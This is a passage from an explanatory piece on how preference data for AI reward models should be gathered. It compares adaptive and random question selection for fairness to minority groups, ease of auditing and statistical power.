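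Halpern and colleagues proved that when people vote on only a few statements each, no plan fixed in advance can guarantee this with a reasonable number of participants. For long enough lists, the number needed in the worst case grows at least with the eleventh power of the number of statements. Doubling the statements would multiply the participants needed by about 2,000, compared with slightly more than two under their adaptive method. Real opinions may be much easier to summarize than the worst case, but the proof shows that random questions aren't automatically fairer to minorities. Polis's weighting doesn't provide the same guarantee because it was designed for a different goal.

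Shorter tests could also let more people take part. A developer collecting 20,000 answers could ask 1,000 people 20 questions each or 2,000 people 10 each. Gelauff found that participants voted on more statements when the total looked manageable, which suggests that length discourages people. A short test with a fixed list of questions would have the same advantage.

Fixed or randomly chosen questions are easier to compare and check than adaptive ones. Halpern and colleagues note that such questions also prevent one voter from influencing what others see. Adaptive systems can be hard to audit. When Gelauff recalculated Polis's opinion groups from the final votes, the number of groups matched Polis's report in only 70 of 112 conversations, because the software builds each grouping on the previous one. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that data picked to suit one model can generalize poorly,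 which matters if a company wants to train later models on the same answers.

A developer could pick most comparisons adaptively but have people from each group of interest judge a separate random set. Testing the reward model and one trained on random pairs against those judgments would provide the missing evidence on accuracy for each group. If accuracy is around 65%, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference requires about 1,450 independent judgments per group for each model. A large company could collect that many, though it would need to deliberately recruit people from small minorities.
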